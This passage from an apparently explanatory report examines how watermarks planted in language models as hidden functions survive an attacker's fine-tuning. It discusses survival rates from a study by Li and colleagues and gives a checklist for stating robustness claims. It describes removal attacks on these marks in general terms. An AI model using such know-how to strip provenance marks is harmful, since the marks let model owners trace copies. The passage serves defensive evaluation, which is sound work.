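Adding functions reduces only the risk that all of them are removed independently. If they all shared the same fate in 10% of cases, even 1,000 functions would leave a 6.1% chance of losing them all.

Differences between models have a similar effect. The 39% survival rate is an average over 12 combinations of model and external dataset, which ranged from 7.3% to 83.6%. If the ten functions survived independently within each combination, the chance of losing all ten would be 47% for the worst combination, almost zero for the best, and about 11% on average, which is 15 times the simple estimate. In the experiment, none of the 12 lost every function, since even the worst answered 8 of 110 questions correctly.

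An owner should therefore make the functions fail for different reasons, by giving each its own random numbers and by mixing Python, C and mathematical formulas. Li and colleagues suggest that this variety also makes the marks harder to find, but they tested each kind of carrier separately. To measure how independently the functions fail, the owner can fine-tune several marked copies on different data and record which functions survive in each.

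### How to state that a mark is robust

A statement such as "the watermark survives fine-tuning" means little unless the owner also describes the attacker and the state of the model afterwards. The fine-tuning test by Li and colleagues shows what readers need to know and how much they can be missing:

| What to state | In the fine-tuning test |
|---|---|
| *Knowledge:* does the attacker know the method, the functions, the marked layers and the external data? | The attacker knows the layers but not the functions |
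| *Data:* which texts does the attacker use, and how many? | Dolly, without marked texts |
| *Compute:* how many steps, at what learning rate, and on which weights? | No figures |
| *Utility lost:* how far do ordinary scores fall? | No figures |
| *Check:* what counts as a match, and how many separate functions survive? | A complete list; no results by function |

The missing utility figures could change the conclusion in either direction. A mark that survives gentle training may disappear under heavier training that still leaves the model useful. If a mark does disappear, the training may have removed it only by ruining the model. Owners should therefore try each attack at several strengths and report the lowest survival rate among the copies that remain useful. For function marks, the measure of usefulness should include programming.

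A complete claim, with invented figures, might read: "We assumed an attacker who knows our method but not our functions, and who has 10,000 ordinary conversations and 24 hours on one graphics processor. We ran five kinds of attack at four strengths each. Every copy whose programming and exam scores stayed within 5% of the marked model's still gave at least seven correct numbers out of nine for at least three of our 20 functions." Another group could repeat this test or try to remove the watermark with a sixth kind of attack.
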